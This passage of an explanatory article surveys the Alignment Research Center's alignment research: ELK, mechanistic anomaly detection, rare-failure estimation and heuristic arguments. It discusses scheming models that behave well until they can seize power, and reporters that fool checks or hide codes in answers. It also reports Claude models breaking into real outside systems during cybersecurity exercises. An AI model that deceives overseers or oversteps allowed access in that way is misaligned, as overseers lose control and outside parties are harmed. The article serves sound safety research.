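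The counterexample is a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is compromised, the predictor can compute that the viewer will keep believing the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter can answer earlier than an honest one if it outputs "safe" as soon as the computation shows either that the diamond is safe or that the viewer will think so. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty favors it.

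None of ARC's proposals survived the game, but ARC was encouraged because several had made it harder for the simulator to succeed. ARC doubted that there was a fundamental obstacle rather than a collection of technical ones. Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### 197 proposals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited other people to submit proposals in a contest held in January and February 2022. Its *ELK prize results* (March 2022) reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to get past all the counterexamples ARC had published so far, but it did not have to solve the problem. ARC found a further counterexample to each main family of winning proposals.

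The most popular idea among the winning proposals was to reward the reporter for giving answers that help a second AI, for instance by letting it reconstruct the predictor's internal state. True answers should carry more useful information than guesses about human beliefs. But a reporter can also encode information in false answers. If nobody can check what is happening on the far side of the moon, the reporter can use its answers about the moon as a code. ARC could block such simple codes by restricting the questions, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

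Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers. A thief might raise a fake screen faster in each of a series of thefts, until the movement falls between two frames of video. The translator would report every theft, but the simulator would switch abruptly to reporting that the diamond is safe once the screen moved too fast to see. It is hard, though, to measure whether the world has changed only slightly. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny change inside the network but may reverse the facts, so an honest translator would have to change its answers abruptly too.

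ARC was surprised by the quality of the entries, but most of them explored ideas it had already considered. By October 2024, ARC had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the ELK report, according to its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*.

### Reading what a model knows

The worst case remained unsolved, but researchers could still ask how well simple methods work on real models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, took up ELK as a project. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), its researchers Mallen, Belrose and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then used probes, which are simple classifiers, to try to recover the right answer from the models' internal activity.

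The best probe closed 89% of the performance gap between prompts where the model answered truthfully and prompts where it did not. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it closed 75%. So a model can give a wrong answer even when the right one is easy to read from its internal activity.

This is encouraging for the simplest strategy in ARC's report, but the experiment was much easier than the problem ARC had in mind. The researchers knew the correct answers, and the models had learned to give wrong ones only when given a cue. In ARC's hard cases, the model's knowledge may not correspond neatly to any human concept, and nobody can check whether the probe is right.

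### Detecting a change of reason

In late 2022 ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, a different way to catch the thief that does not require the model to answer questions. Researchers collect cases in which the video shows the diamond and they are confident it is safe. They then look for an explanation of why the predictor predicts a diamond on the video in those cases, which should be that there is a diamond in front of a working camera. When the predictor later predicts a diamond, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If it predicts a diamond because a thief has put up a screen, that explanation does not account for the prediction, and the system raises an alarm.

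This avoids the choice between translator and simulator, because nobody has to find the concept "diamond" inside the network or trust a reporter's account of it. ARC hoped the method would also catch a model that behaves well in deployment for a different reason than in training, such as waiting for a chance to seize power. Mallen, Belrose and colleagues had some success with an early version. Given one truthful and one untruthful case chosen at random, their detector rated the untruthful one as more anomalous about 95% of the time.

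But their models switched to a different way of answering whenever they saw a particular name, which is a fairly conspicuous change. In a real vault, almost every new situation differs from the training cases. A new lock might keep the diamond safe in a way the old explanation does not cover, and the detector would need to distinguish this from a fake screen. Flagging every new mechanism would prevent the vault from ever doing anything new, but allowing too many could let a thief's trick through. To tell harmless mechanisms from tricks, ARC would need a precise account of when two outcomes have the same cause.

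ARC does not have one. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, writes that nobody has turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He could not explain how the method would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either, although many colleagues remained optimistic. He lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on explaining why models perform well.

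Christiano's current plan can make some progress without eliciting latent knowledge. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), he suggests using an explanation of a model to estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. This chance should jump when a model starts trying to take over, even if nobody investigates. The estimate concerns only what people would observe, so ARC does not first have to define "takeover" in terms of the model's internal workings.

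The exception is a takeover so thorough that even an investigation would find nothing, which is the original problem of the perfect fake screen. To handle that, ARC would have to refer to the diamond itself and not just to evidence of it. Christiano's idea is to define the diamond's presence as whatever causes the regular patterns people observe when a diamond is there. He calls his thoughts about why this should work "far from a complete story". ARC has not spent much time on the question recently, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

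## From worst-case reliability to heuristic arguments

ARC's search for explanations is also its approach to reliability and robustness, the first problem listed in the 2017 post. Christiano's main hope for solving that problem then was adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs that make it misbehave.

### Failures too rare to find

Adversarial training fixes only the failures that somebody finds. Suppose a model behaves disastrously on one input in a billion. A developer who tests a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If users then send the model a billion inputs, there is a 63% chance of at least one disaster. ARC's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a sample without failures also looks the same whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

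An adversary is better at finding failures than random testing because it looks where they are likely. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). Its researchers trained a classifier to filter out story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, and built a tool that helped people find continuations the classifier missed. After adversarial training, people using the tool could still find failures, but they needed 26 minutes to find one instead of 13.

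Some failures come from situations that no tester thought of. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, after being told they had no internet access. Its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and that could not be solved within the permitted scope.

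Christiano later added verification and interpretability to his list of methods, but both have limits. Verification could cover every input at once, but it needs a formal specification of acceptable behaviour, and nobody knows how to write one. Interpretability might reveal a flaw that no test has triggered, but if developers keep training away the flaws they can see, the only ones left may be those they cannot understand.

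In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposed keeping adversarial training but changing how developers measure failure. A detector labels each output catastrophic or harmless. An adversary adjusts the input distribution to maximize the probability of a catastrophe, and training adjusts the model to minimize it. Both steps require estimating that probability, even when it is too small to measure by running the model. ARC wants to calculate it from the network's structure.

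### Guessing without proof

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe things they cannot prove. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, described one way they do this. To estimate the average of a product XY without knowing how X and Y are related, assume that they are independent and multiply their averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

If somebody later points out a connection between X and Y, revise the estimate. This is a heuristic argument.

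Some pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near 10,000, about 11% of numbers are prime, so if x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 1.2% of the time. But a large prime x is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 2.4%. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers it to about 1.6%. For x and x + 1, the starting estimate is also about 1.2%, but it falls to zero once we notice that one of the two numbers must be even.

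The example also shows that a correct argument can make an estimate worse. Noticing only that both numbers are odd moves the estimate from 1.2% to 2.4%, which is further from 1.6%.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that would take any mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess of its value. They listed six properties the program should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and irrelevant arguments should not change its answer. They knew of no program that had all six.

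### Three conditions at once

ARC gives an example of how such reasoning could estimate the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has seen. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the model. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about a million runs, or 3 million for all three.

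The estimate is correct only if the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A model that waits for an opportunity to misbehave could easily have conditions connected in this way, so ARC needs an explanation of the network that shows these connections. ARC expects an algorithm, not people, to read the explanation and calculate the estimate, since the explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself.

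### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges its estimates against random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture about any type of network M. It holds that there is an estimator G and, for any parameters θ the network might have, an explanation π of roughly the same length as θ. Given π, G should meet two bounds for every error tolerance ε:

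- Time: O((1/ε²) × the time M takes to run once)
- Error: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

Here c is a context, such as the question of interest, and x is the rest of the input, which varies at random. The bounds match the time and error of sampling 1/ε² inputs. If ε is 0.01, G is allowed to take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its typical error must be at most 1% of the standard deviation of the outputs.

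Because G has to answer for contexts chosen at random, the explanation cannot simply contain the right answer for G to copy. However, the error bound is an average over contexts, so it does not cover a context that an adversary picks.

G must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Loosely, G must deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and the explanation suggests only that its average output is 0. G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 outputs but still uses 0 for all the other inputs, so its estimate is about 0.0001. It can return 1 only if the explanation supplies a reason.

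The rule that causes this seemingly perverse behavior also stops the estimator from trusting a model just because it behaved well in tests. ARC hopes that an estimator that always matches sampling will do far better than sampling on trained networks, because those networks have so much structure to exploit. But nobody can prove or refute the principle in general until somebody defines "mechanistic".

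### Paying twice

An explanation is useful only if somebody can find it, so ARC has a version of the principle in which an algorithm tracks the network during training and builds the explanation as it goes. ARC's Mike Winer gives a reason from cryptography for doing this. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a finished network were scrambled like this, analysing its weights would be hopeless, but an observer could still have seen each piece of structure appear during training.

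If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total computation doubles. ARC calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". The 2017 post set a stricter standard, requiring alignment's share of the total resources to fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. Here the share would stay at half whatever the system's size, and a rival who skipped the explanation could put twice as much computing power into training.

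ARC has kept a weaker form of the requirement. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training itself. Meeting that standard would stop the overhead from growing as models grow, but would not reduce it.

### Rare words

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024) describes ARC's first experiment on rare outputs. ARC tried to estimate how often random text would make a small language model, with one, two or four layers, choose a particular next token. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method was limited to the computing power needed to run the model about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

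ARC compared two approaches. *Importance sampling* draws inputs that make the rare token more likely, then corrects for oversampling them. *Activation extrapolation* fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores and estimates the rare token's probability from the distribution's tail. The better version splits the activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then pair any first part with any second part, turning 65,000 real samples into more than 4 billion synthetic ones.

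Both approaches beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better. This was awkward for ARC, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, and training a model on those inputs is essentially adversarial training again. Activation extrapolation can work even when nobody can find such an input. For example, it is practically impossible to find an input that makes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, produce a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate how often that output occurs by treating the outputs as random.

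The test was also much simpler than the real problem. ARC chose every input token independently and looked at single output tokens, while a real catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions. ARC's scoring measure also broke down whenever a method estimated zero, so ARC first adjusted the estimates with fitted constants. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) objects that this adjustment requires knowing the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

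### Wide random networks

The strongest result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They gave the networks random weights and estimated their average output over random inputs without running the networks on any of them.

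The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works through the network layer by layer. At each layer it calculates statistics called cumulants: the mean of each unit's value, then how the values vary together, then higher-order cumulants that measure departures from a bell curve. It ignores cumulants above a chosen order, which amounts to assuming that the values have no more complicated relationships.

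For a network with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their method needs time proportional to only n/ε² if the target error is small enough and the units apply polynomial functions. In tests with 256 units per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

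The advantage was even larger for rare events. With roughly the computation needed for 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than always guessing zero. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling.

The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another random network. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The method matters because ordinary training may never include a very rare disaster, and so may never teach the model to avoid one. Training on a mechanistic estimate could account for the disaster without anyone having seen it.

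ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so if ARC could update its explanation after each step of training, it would have an explanation of the trained network. Updating the explanation is harder, because some of the high-order cumulants that the method ignores may be the important ones in a trained network, and ARC does not yet have a general way to find out which.

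### What ARC cannot explain

ARC has a collection of very small trained networks called AlgZoo. One has 432 parameters, compared with trillions in leading language models, and correctly picks out the second-largest of ten numbers about 95% of the time. ARC wants to derive that accuracy from the weights at least as efficiently as it can be measured by running the network. In August 2026 Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet do this even for the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone".

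Winer admits that ARC has no non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to describe a network's structure and use the description to improve an estimate. He says continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

A perfect estimator could calculate how often a model does something, but somebody would still have to define which outcomes are good. Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

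### Objections from a former researcher

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. In a 2025 critique, he doubted that every surprising mathematical fact has a short explanation, and he found the prospect of a formal language for heuristic arguments daunting. He worried most about the facts that a network learns from data.

GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because it has memorised the name, which it could not have derived without knowing American history. An explanation of GPT-2 therefore has to include some facts that it leaves unexplained. But "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" must not be one of them, because a deceptive model would also fit that description until it had a reason to behave badly.

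ARC hoped to avoid drawing this line by hand. It would write a loss function that scores explanations, then use an automatic search with limited compute to determine what was worth explaining. Matolcsi could not see why the search would use that compute to explain scheming. A model's hidden plans don't affect its performance in training, and neither do many harmless details that the search would have to ignore.

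One reader replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem, since nobody specifies which facts a network should memorise and which it should derive from a general rule. Matolcsi answered that ordinary training can solve that problem and still produce a schemer, whereas ARC's search has to expose the schemer every time.

Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, replied that the strongest argument for the work did not depend on the whole plan. If ARC could develop heuristic arguments far enough to apply them convincingly to neural networks, he thought they would probably be useful for something. After further thought, he conceded that Matolcsi was basically right that ARC could not avoid the problem in any realistic application, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. He still expected explanations to be easier to work out in purely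 mathematical settings first, but agreed that ARC should give the data problem some attention in the meantime.

By 2026 Winer had a partial answer, which was to use ordinary sampling to learn about the data, such as how often people ask for help with homework, and to keep mechanistic analysis for the model. Training may have shaped the model to fool people, but nothing has shaped the data that way. This gives ARC a way to treat the inputs, but not a way to decide which of the facts stored inside a network it can safely leave unexplained.

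### Christiano's bet

Christiano returned to ARC knowing most of these difficulties. In *Returning to ARC* he gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects the world to gain months or years by slowing down, and to spend much of that time dealing with emergencies. He wants a fundamentally different method to be under development before then, and considers ARC's the most promising.

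The plan assumes that everything a computation does has a good explanation, including the behaviour of the largest neural networks. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising regularity they have found. The plan also assumes that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Gradient descent, the method that trains networks, finds behaviours far too complicated for people to design, and ARC hopes it can find the explanations too. Christiano gives this less than even odds.

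The history of mathematics supports the second bet less strongly than the first. Mathematicians have often taken decades to explain a pattern that someone noticed quickly. Such delays are a problem if ARC has to find the explanations, though not for the claim that they exist.

Overall, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about behaviour that sampling cannot answer. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

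He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. That is unusually quick for a theoretical programme, and it partly addresses the 2019 commenter's worry about years of work without finding out whether the approach succeeds. The AlgZoo models are an obvious place to look for progress.

### "Learning the right model" again

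ARC's plan resembles "learning the right model", the 2017 post's long shot, which would match a system's structure to the process that generated its data. In both, the reason to trust a system would come from its structure, not only from test results.

But ARC would let developers train whatever network performs best, whether or not it has the right structure, and would then explain what the network had learned, however ugly or mistaken. This avoids the restriction on design that made the older approach so unpromising for competitive systems, though explaining the network takes extra work. The explanation is also used differently. Under the older approach, a developer who had learned the right model could expect it to generalise well. ARC's estimate might show that a model will generalise badly, and developers could then train the model to reduce the estimated risk.

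The older problem returns when ARC deals with real-world inputs. Nobody can write down the distribution of everything people might ask an AI system, so ARC would have to learn a model of it from examples. Christiano acknowledges that this model would need to generalise well. ARC hopes to keep it separate from the system that acts, so that only a description of the world has to generalise well.
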